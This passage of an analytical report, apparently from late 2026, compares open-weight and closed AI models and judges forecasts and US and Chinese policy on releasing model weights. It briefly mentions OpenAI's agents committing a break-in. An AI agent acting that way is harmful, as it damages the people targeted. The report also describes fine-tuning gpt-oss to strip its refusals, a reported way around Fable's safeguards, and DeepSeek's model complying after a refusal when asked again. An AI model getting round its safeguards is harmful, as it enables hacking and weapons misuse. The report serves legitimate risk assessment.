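The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind closed models, and on yaroslavvb's figures its lag was 2.2 months, the smallest on record. CAISI estimated eight months. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by at most three percentage points on public mathematics problems. But it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language whose tasks CAISI keeps private.

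Open developers may tune their models to public tests more than closed ones do. Lambert assumes that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American labs do, because they want to appear close behind. But in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) he called it "incredibly naive" to explain their progress that way, since the models also perform well in actual use.

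CAISI's result deserves considerable weight because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the scores and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. Private tests can understate a model's ability, though. The LessWrong post warned that testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose mistakes can lower the scores. CAISI avoided that problem by using its own servers. In its July tests, however, it turned off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less from them than the scores suggest.

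#### Kimi K3

The lag also varies by field. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of building websites, so it had no lag on that skill.

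A week later the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking. It was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and never took control of the program, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

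The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for this unevenness. A distilled model learns most about the subjects its developer asked about, and closed companies may refuse to answer questions about hacking. This is plausible, but Moonshot may simply have trained the model more on web design.

AISI had warned that the lag of 4 to 7 months might not last, because two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large gains in hacking ability. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. In October, Epoch AI measured a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, which fits AISI's warning, although the two groups used different tests. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, despite this lag, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for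 roughly $1,000 each.

#### Models nobody outside has seen

All these figures compare release dates, but a closed laboratory may have a model long before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues considered the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public. If so, Amazon's Ergo, which matched Fable 5 after 175 days, was 289 days behind what Anthropic had internally. Amazon presumably also had Ergo for a while before publishing it, so the true lag is smaller, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

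#### Months and points

The gap in scores between open-weight and closed models can change while the lag in time stays the same. Epoch AI found an average difference of 8 ECI points in early 2026, when the lag was 4 months, so closed models were gaining about two points a month. If closed models began to gain four points a month, open-weight models that stayed four months behind would trail by 16 points, and users would notice the difference.

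In the summer of 2026, by contrast, the gap in scores shrank much more than the lag in months. In June GLM-5.2 was nine points and 3.4 months behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By September the best open-weight model trailed by only three points, according to Mozilla, yet Raschka put Kimi K3's lag on a related index at 95 days, or 3.1 months. Reports that China had nearly caught up and reports that it was still a few months behind could therefore both cite good data.

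### Forecasts that the gap would close

In June 2026 Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, made the most precise forecast of the lag. It was partly a joke, and Dborin advised readers to cash in their pensions and fly to a remote island. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) measured the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December.

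He then repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks from the same company. The average lag across all of them had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other tests. Dborin concluded that the same models could support either a forecast of parity by Christmas or a forecast of a gap that never closes.

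On 3 December the best open-weight model scored 337 on Raschka's index and the best closed one, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka used a different index from Dborin because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in the Intelligence Index between versions. But a model 93 days behind on one broad index is unlikely to be level on the other, so the trend line's prediction of zero lag failed. The flat line overestimated the lag on Raschka's measure and underestimated it on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, but it was much closer to both than zero was.

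Extrapolating in a straight line was always a poor way to forecast the lag. An open developer that learns from its rivals' models can't begin until those models exist, and then it has to train and release its own. The lag therefore can't reach zero unless an open developer makes the next advance itself.

Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures could be similarly misleading. The length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up after about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Mozilla did not make that forecast and described its calculation as simplified. It also noted that the gap "resets every release cycle", which is a good reason not to extrapolate either trend.

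Kimi K3 led Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, to write that the old gap of six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On Raschka's index, the gap was 95 days, or nearly 14 weeks. But Kimi K3 scored higher on the agent benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only seven weeks before the date set for Kimi's weights. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their own daily work. Fedasiuk's claim therefore holds on those benchmarks but not on Raschka's index, and it was clearly wrong for hacking.

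Cloutier and colleagues found that catch-up times roughly halved, from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to 4.8 months in the era of agents, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. Another halving would imply a forecast of about 2.4 months. However, the trend depends on which closed model is used for the comparison. The same article counts six months before GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2, and with that figure the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

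| Forecast or claim | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Time, 2024: the gap could shrink if Meta releases Llama 4 openly | It shrank, but because of DeepSeek | Mixed |
| Dborin's trend line: the lag reaches zero on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Failed |
| Dborin's warning: across many tests the lag stays just under five months | About three to seven months on the autumn's measures | Held approximately |
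| Fedasiuk, July 2026: the gap is close to a matter of weeks | About 7 or 14 weeks for Kimi K3, depending on the tests | Mixed |
| Lambert, April 2026: open models keep chasing without catching up | Closed models lead on every broad index | Held so far |
| Cloutier and colleagues' trend: the catch-up time halves in each era | No later era has run its course | Not yet due |

In late 2024, some Metaculus forecasters doubted that an open-weight model would be at the frontier in 2026, and they proved more accurate than the trend line.

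### What keeps the gap at months

Lambert attributes the steady lag partly to money. Developers now improve their models mainly by letting them practise on tasks that a computer can check, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. Outside companies build these practice environments. A few leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new ones, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert compares this to the economics of chip factories. A follower that accepts being some months late can stay close on a much smaller budget.

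Distillation and the knowledge that a new method works also let followers catch up quickly, but neither helps them get in front.

The gap could widen if the frontier moves to work where training material is harder to buy. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, but accountants, lawyers and hospitals keep most of their records private. Lambert expects open models to struggle in these fields. He thinks closed laboratories have a strong reason to move into them, because customers will switch to cheaper models once those models code well enough. Mozilla's comparison of Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 offers some early evidence of this. The widest gap on the rating scale was in professional office work, where Fable led by 92 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, judges would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time.

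Closed laboratories could also keep their best models private. The measured lag might not change, because outsiders could not test those models, but developers who are behind could no longer train on the best models' answers. If the private models then sped up their owners' research, as Kokotajlo expects, the actual lag would grow.

The last possibility is that developers release no open model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, in which case the lag would reach a year on 1 September 2027.

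## 2023 to 2026: forecasts that releases would stop at dangerous capability

Developers might publish nothing better than Kimi K3.1 Pro because they, or their governments, fear what a better model could do. Cottier thought open diffusion was more likely than not to shrink after 2027, and this fear is now the more plausible of his two reasons. Kokotajlo said that, given the obvious risks, an open model as good as the best model of early 2027 was "not at all guaranteed". In 2026, AI became good enough at attacking software to seriously test such expectations for the first time.

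### Three steps that can each fail

The argument behind these forecasts runs as follows:

1. AI models become able to give serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or attack important computer systems.
2. Their developers, or the governments that control those developers, notice.
3. Releases stop.

People disagree about when the first step has happened, and some have announced it too early. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, recalled that GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had each set off alarm about open models that later passed. But he conceded that image generators had crossed a real line, since anyone can download one and fake pictures of people without their consent. Developers kept publishing them anyway. The argument therefore holds only if the harm is severe enough to change developers' behaviour, and visible harm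 to other people has not always done that.

The second step can fail because models can gain skills their developers did not plan for. Anthropic did not train its model Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model became good at hacking because it became good at programming and reasoning. A developer that tests only the skills it meant to teach could publish a dangerous model without knowing it.

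The third step requires every capable developer to hold back. Suppose six companies could publish a dangerous model and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of deciding against it. The chance that all six hold back is

0.8⁶ ≈ 26 per cent

In practice, the six companies' decisions are linked. A terrible incident could persuade all six to hold back at once, while one company's release would give the other five less reason to do so. Because the companies work in different countries, no single government can stop them all. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a decision by the Chinese government could do more to limit releases than any company's promise.

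Developers may also decide that publishing a model good at hacking does more good than harm. In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because safeguards made the leading American models refuse to help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of such releases, called this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case is a good argument against banning every open model that can hack, but a weaker one for publishing the strongest models, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and still good enough for the investigation.

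### What people forecast and promised

Sutskever made the best-known forecast in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4 without explaining how it was trained. He predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Business Insider also reported his reason, that models were becoming more potent and would at some point make it "quite easy, if one wanted, to cause a great deal of harm".

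When The Verge asked Sutskever why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied, "Flat out, we were wrong," according to the text reproduced on downes.ca. He added that if one believes AGI will eventually be "extremely, unbelievably potent", publishing it makes no sense. His claim about what people should do with an extremely powerful AI has no date, but his prediction about what everyone would believe within a few years can be scored.

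In an earlier statement that Willison republished in 2024, he had written that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Bostrom had described the same combination of early openness and later restriction in 2017. A Stanford talk published by STVP (2024) presents openness as a way to keep a few companies from controlling a powerful technology, but one that becomes hard to defend if a user could one day tell an AI to carry out a biological project by itself.

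In April 2024, three months before his letter praising open source, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not release a model if there were a qualitative change in what it could do and Meta thought releasing it would be irresponsible. In a July 2025 letter, he promised more vaguely to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards one of the listed catastrophes unless it could first reduce the risk. It would stop developing a model that "uniquely" made such a catastrophe possible. These conditions are more useful than the interview, but Meta decides whether a model meets them. The word "uniquely" also means that a model would no longer meet the condition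 for stopping development if a competitor had already made a similarly dangerous one available to everyone.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected open models to win. He thought fears about existing language models were exaggerated. In 2023 he argued that AI would become the store of all human knowledge, and that its platforms therefore had to be open so everyone could contribute. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he took it as a sign that open models were overtaking proprietary ones. He did not give a date when releases might become unsafe.

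Lambert also expected releases to continue, but was less sure that they should. In April 2026 he accepted that cyberattacks might be a red line beyond which publishing a model becomes "morally grey". He still opposed a general ban, arguing that a country that stopped building the best open models would lose its influence over them to one that continued.

### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

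OpenAI released weights again in August 2025, 29 months after Sutskever's forecast. Developers had usually tested whether the version they were about to release would refuse dangerous requests, but that is a poor measure of an open-weight model's risk, because anyone can train the refusals away. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models for harm before its release, as an attacker might.

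The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on a test of scientific knowledge.

They then trained it separately in two fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser, expert questions, and laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

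| Field | What training for harm achieved | Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | Large gains, partly because the model no longer refused; still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
| Biology, tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser | About equal |
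| Hacking | Little or no gain; no success in simulated networks without hints | Worse on the challenges |

OpenAI calls a model's biological ability "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and had judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both fields even after this training. OpenAI also checked whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already did about as well on most tests.

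This was a much better test than anyone had run on GPT-2, but it could still have missed something. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, with no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws, and they gave the model only simple tools. They also did not train the competing open models for harm, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were, which would exaggerate how much danger gpt-oss added.

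OpenAI's decision fits the argument that releases would stop at dangerous capability, since it set a threshold, tested the model and published it only after finding it below the threshold. But the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model above it. The comparison with other open models has the same weakness as Meta's "uniquely" and OpenAI's comparison between successive versions of GPT-2. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and warned that a series of small advances could take open models to a High or even critical level, so developers should also consider the total risk. They thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

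### Mythos and the wait for an open equal

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and did not let the public use it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the evidence in *Claude Mythos #2*. Within weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system famous for its security, was 27 years old.

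An attacker who finds a flaw also needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do damage. In one of Anthropic's tests, its previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws into working exploits less than 1 per cent of the time, while Mythos Preview did so 72.4 per cent of the time. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

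Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave model access to a group of companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It paid for up to $100 million of their use. The aim was to repair as much software as possible before others had a similar model.

The restriction on public access lasted about two months. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that route questions on certain topics to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It released Mythos 5, a version with some of the safeguards removed, only to selected defenders. A developer that publishes weights can't make this compromise, because the safeguards work only while the model runs on the developer's own servers.

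Mythos shows that a developer can notice a danger and hold back a product it could have sold. But Anthropic had never published the weights of its leading models, so its decision does not test whether open releases will stop. That will be tested when a company that publishes weights has a model as capable as Mythos.

Lambert estimated that open developers usually reproduce a closed laboratory's capability after 6 to 18 months, which would mean matching Mythos Preview between October 2026 and October 2027. An anonymous website, Citizen Hacker, extended the trend of the best scores so far on tests of reasoning, software engineering and hacking, and counted down to the day when an unrestricted model would match Mythos on all three. AISI would not use the lag it had measured to predict when open models would repeat such a large jump.

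Zhipu's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, came closest:

| Test | Mythos | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (scientific reasoning) | 94.5% (Preview) | 91.7% |
| CyberGym (finding and triggering known flaws) | 83.1% (Preview), 83.8% (Mythos 5) | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (attacking well-defended software) | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | 54.4% |

An open developer matched Mythos Preview on CyberGym in four months, two months sooner than the short end of Lambert's range. In April the best open-weight model had scored 68.7 per cent. But the best models' scores on CyberGym are now so close that the test barely distinguishes between them. Epoch AI noted in June that the best models had little room left to improve on any test of finding flaws, whereas newer tests of exploiting flaws showed Mythos Preview far ahead of its predecessors. GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, although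 it had more than doubled its own predecessor's score of 24.4 per cent.

Epoch AI's October measurement also put it well behind the best closed models. So no open-weight model is publicly known to have matched Mythos on the ability that most worried Anthropic, and the time range Lambert forecast has ten months left.

A weaker model can still be dangerous, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed. Lambert had argued that few people could run an open Mythos, because it might need about a hundred expensive processors at roughly $10,000 a day. That would limit someone working alone in secret, but hosting companies rent out open-weight models by the word. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task but usually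 complied when the testers asked again. Renting does give the hosting company a chance to notice an attack.

### A two-week delay

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. When it announced the model, it said this skill was strong enough that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and improved its safety controls. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model for such work, in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were released.

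Zhipu defended the release by arguing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over a thousand of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, president of Zhipu's competitor OpenAI, warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights are now on Hugging Face.

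This release is the closest so far to a direct test of the forecast that releases would stop at dangerous capability. Its developer found a dangerous capability, disclosed it publicly, paused, and then published the model. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, although that model could barely write a consistent story.

Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 a day early. The British and American institutes had by then found the model far behind the best closed models at hacking, so someone who expected releases to stop at dangerous capability could say that Kimi K3 had not reached that point.

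### Why Chinese companies publish

Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, explained why the company releases open models in an interview quoted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Zhipu's best model in 2024 was closed. Zhipu's managers then saw from the success of DeepSeek's R1 that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. He also thought that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu could enter that market only with an open model.

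A shortage of chips gives companies another reason to publish weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Scientific American reported that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after introducing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computers to serve them. Publishing the model's weights let other companies run it on their own machines.

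The Chinese government also benefits. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Taipei Times (2026) published an argument that abandoning open release could hurt China more than continuing it.

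These reasons all still apply when a model becomes dangerous. A more capable model brings more fame and more users, so the pressure to publish grows along with the risk. This growing pressure is the main thing missing from the simple three-step argument.

Some Chinese companies do withhold models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then resumed publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Alibaba's reason was probably commercial, because a large cloud provider has the computers to serve customers itself. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to models such as GLM-5.5 to American chip restrictions and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation.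 A forecaster counting releases in the autumn of 2026 could therefore have mistaken a shortage of computing power for caution about dangerous capabilities.

### What Beijing has decided so far

People have predicted since January 2025 that China's government would end open releases. This expectation was strongest in July 2026, when the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that the limits could cover open-weight models and unreleased ones. Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) cited analysts who thought policy might be about to change.

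Chinese scholars had proposed several rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University wanted simple registration for basic models, a security assessment for frontier models, and in principle no publication of technology essential to national security. Huang Li went further and proposed barring any model whose weights could help someone synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's rule would apparently have barred GLM-5.3.

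The draft that the government published on 16 October was much milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export restrictions. As *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) explains, the list would include large models that meet any of these conditions:

- more than 10²⁶ operations of training
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the ten most capable in the world

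Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the second limit. But open-source technology would get a licence automatically when the company reported it, and anything already public would be exempt. According to an account affiliated with state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to publish.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that the rules apply to handing over the technology and would not restrict foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or API. The government would therefore know about each open release and could later make the automatic licence discretionary, but for now it has chosen to let the releases go ahead.

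Webster gives a persuasive account of what might turn the Chinese government against open releases. He doubts that dissidents using downloaded models would, since the state already watches the networks they would need. A serious cyberattack on China could, as could proof that a model had helped to make a pathogen. Officials may also think it is safe to wait, because American laboratories are some months ahead and will probably meet new dangers first. That reasoning is sensible if dangers become apparent soon after a closed model appears, but it fails if attackers wait for a version without safeguards, or if China publishes a dangerous model before anyone understands what its American predecessor could do.

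### Failed, or not yet tested

| Forecast or promise | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, 2023: within a few years everyone will see that open-sourcing AI is unwise | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and many Chinese companies have published weights since | Failed |
| Sutskever: it makes no sense to publish extremely powerful AGI | Nobody has built it | Not yet due |
| Zuckerberg, 2024: Meta will withhold a model if releasing it would be irresponsible | Meta keeps its best models closed, but it also sells access to them | Mixed |
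| Lambert, 2026: an open model matches Mythos in 6 to 18 months | Matched on CyberGym after four months; still behind on exploits | Mixed; interim |
| Various observers since 2025: Beijing will end open releases | It drafted rules that license them automatically | Has not happened; no date |

Sutskever could argue that his forecast needs more time, since "a few years" has no exact length. But after three years and nine months, opinion has not moved steadily his way, and his former company is among those that changed course. He was wrong about what people would come to believe, though the view he expected them to adopt may still prove right.

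The wider forecast that releases will stop at dangerous capability is harder to judge, because its supporters can always say that the real danger will come with the next model. Developers of open models may already have passed one threshold, in biology, without stopping. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High capability in biology. If open models trailed by their usual four to six months, they reached the same level around the start of 2026, and companies kept releasing them. But nobody has shown that the usual lag held in biology, and OpenAI may have applied the label before the model fully met the standard for it.

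We can tell a failed forecast from an untested one only if its supporters name the threshold before a model reaches it. Someone would then have to test an open developer's model after fine-tuning it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because a model that refuses harmful requests may become dangerous soon after release, once users fine-tune it. If the model crosses the threshold and the developer knowingly publishes it, the forecast has failed for that threshold. If the developer withholds it, we need to know why. The developer is probably acting out of caution if it withholds only that model and publishes the rest, but it may only want the revenue if it closes all its models at once.

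Developers can also weaken the dangerous skill and publish the rest of the model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, and Lambert put the resulting drop at about one point on a general index. Whether this counts as stopping at dangerous capability depends on how easily others can restore the skill. OpenAI's experiment suggests that refusals are easy to remove, but that knowledge a model never learned may be harder to add.

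Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits would make a good threshold, because Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to offer even through an API without special safeguards. If Lambert's range is right, some company that normally publishes its weights will have a model that writes exploits as well by October 2027, and may have one already.

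## 2023 to 2026: US policy from study to endorsement

The US government lets American companies publish their models, and since 2025 it has encouraged them to, although many forecasters expected restrictions. The Chinese government has drafted rules that would let its companies keep publishing theirs.

### What forecasters expected

Aschenbrenner thought the government would take charge of the most advanced AI research by 2027 or 2028, which would leave laboratories little freedom to publish. An *AI 2027* co-author expected open models to face restrictions if AI mastered cyberwarfare. Neither gave a probability, but people betting on similar questions did.

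In early 2025, 534 traders bet about $162,000 on whether the government would bar most Americans from DeepSeek's models by the end of June, according to Struct's *DeepSeek banned in US before July*. The government imposed no such ban. Manifold's *Will 3+ prominent US politicians advocate for banning open-weight AI models* covered only calls for a ban by March 2026, and traders put the chance at 37 per cent in October 2025. One trader had bet against it partly because Llama 4 had failed. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, the same trader thought the company's safety work did not make future open releases safe but would give politicians an excuse to avoid the subject.

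Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* shows that in March 2026 traders on the exchange Kalshi gave a 32 per cent chance that a bill regulating AI would become law before 2027. A law limiting how developers train language models or restricting Americans' use of foreign models would count. Many laws that don't affect open weights would also count, so the implied chance of a law against open models was below 32 per cent.

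Another exchange, Polymarket, had a more direct question. Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026* recorded a 17 per cent chance on 15 July. To count, a ban had to be aimed at ordinary public access, not just government use. People had traded only $262 on the question since it opened, so one bettor could have set the price.

### A study and a recommendation to wait

In his executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on powerful models whose weights were widely available (section 4.6, Federal Register, 2023). The consultation had to cover possible rules, the danger that people would remove a model's safeguards, and the benefits to research, including safety research. The order did not restrict the release of weights.

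In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended monitoring for risks without restricting any model then available. NTIA (2024) had too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* described the administration as neither endorsing restrictions nor ruling them out.

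NTIA proposed a way to decide later whether to restrict a model. For each risk, officials would choose a warning sign, a threshold and a possible response in advance. If a model crossed the threshold and the added risk substantially outweighed the benefit, the government could allow the public to use it only through a hosted service, or stop its distribution altogether. But NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks, and that restrictions would depend heavily on other countries agreeing to them.

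NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway". Because a release can't be reversed, a restriction works best if it takes effect before an open model has the capability it targets. The lag shrank from about 16 months for GPT-4 to between three and eight months by most 2026 measures. NTIA's report came nine months after Biden's order, so a government that waited for a dangerous closed model before commissioning a similar study would probably finish too late.

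The report also showed how quickly definitions go out of date. Biden's order defined the models of concern partly as having at least tens of billions of parameters. By the time NTIA reported, Meta's Llama 3 8B, though too small to qualify, outperformed the qualifying Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

### An export rule that exempted published weights

On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced export controls on model weights. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls them the first export controls on AI models. A company would need a licence to send the weights of a very large closed model abroad. The bureau would normally approve exports to close allies such as Britain and Japan and refuse the rest.

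Published weights were exempt, because US export regulations do not cover technology that anyone can obtain. They also determined which closed models needed a licence. If *C* is the number of operations used to train the most advanced published model, a closed model came under the rule only if its training took at least

max(10²⁶, *C*)

operations. Suppose a laboratory has trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and needs a licence to export it. If another company publishes a leading model trained with 4 × 10²⁶, the closed one no longer needs a licence. A company that trained a published model further and kept the result private was also exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of *C*, whichever was higher.

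This made sense if the aim was to protect only what foreigners couldn't already download. But it also meant that any developer, including a Chinese one, could weaken the American controls by publishing a big enough model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares such controls to guarding a factory after its blueprints have gone online. It also explains that closing the gap would be hard because American law has long protected computer code as speech.

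ArentFox Schiff expected that the incoming Trump administration, which included many critics of China, would not reverse course on AI export controls "anytime soon". Four months later the administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) notes that officials called the rule too complex and bureaucratic but had not formally withdrawn it by that October.

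### The 2025 endorsement

In July 2025 the Trump administration went further than NTIA had. Its AI Action Plan told federal agencies to create a supportive environment for open models, while leaving each developer to decide whether to publish. It gave several reasons:

- Start-ups can adapt open models without depending on a closed provider.
- Companies and government bodies can use them with sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company.
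- Academic researchers need access to the weights.
- Open models could become global standards, so the United States should have leading ones built on American values.

Agencies were to help start-ups and universities get computing power, and NTIA was to help small businesses adopt open models.

NTIA had made similar points about innovation and research in 2024. The argument about global standards became more prominent in 2025, probably because DeepSeek had shown that Chinese models might set the standard. State of AI explains the reasoning: each installation of an open model can draw developers and tools towards the country that made it. The administration supported American open models in particular from the beginning. Its 2025 plan also told the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda and censorship.

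### Testing before release

Mythos Preview led officials to pay more attention to hacking. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, received them. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that officials had until 1 August to decide which models the reviews would cover, using classified tests of hacking ability. Such tests could apply equally to open and closed models.

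Ten days later, the government took much stronger action against a closed developer, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Manifold, *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives*). Lambert (2026) wrote in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* that the concern was a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon had reported to the White House. The government could impose this temporary suspension only because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled.

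Polymarket's traders seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to Orrery, in early July they gave a 44 per cent chance that the government would remove public access to another major model during 2026, compared with 17 per cent for a ban on an open one. The size of the difference means little because so little money was at stake. But a government that wants quick results can more easily act against a company that can switch its model off.

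In August, the White House prepared a framework for the reviews. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models. It would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had not published the framework, so the exemption's exact wording was not public.

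Two weeks later, the White House released a strategy listing 15 technologies critical to national security. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages, although AI was on the list with 12 subfields. This is weak evidence that support for open weights had cooled, because the strategy's lists were not meant to be complete and the White House science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

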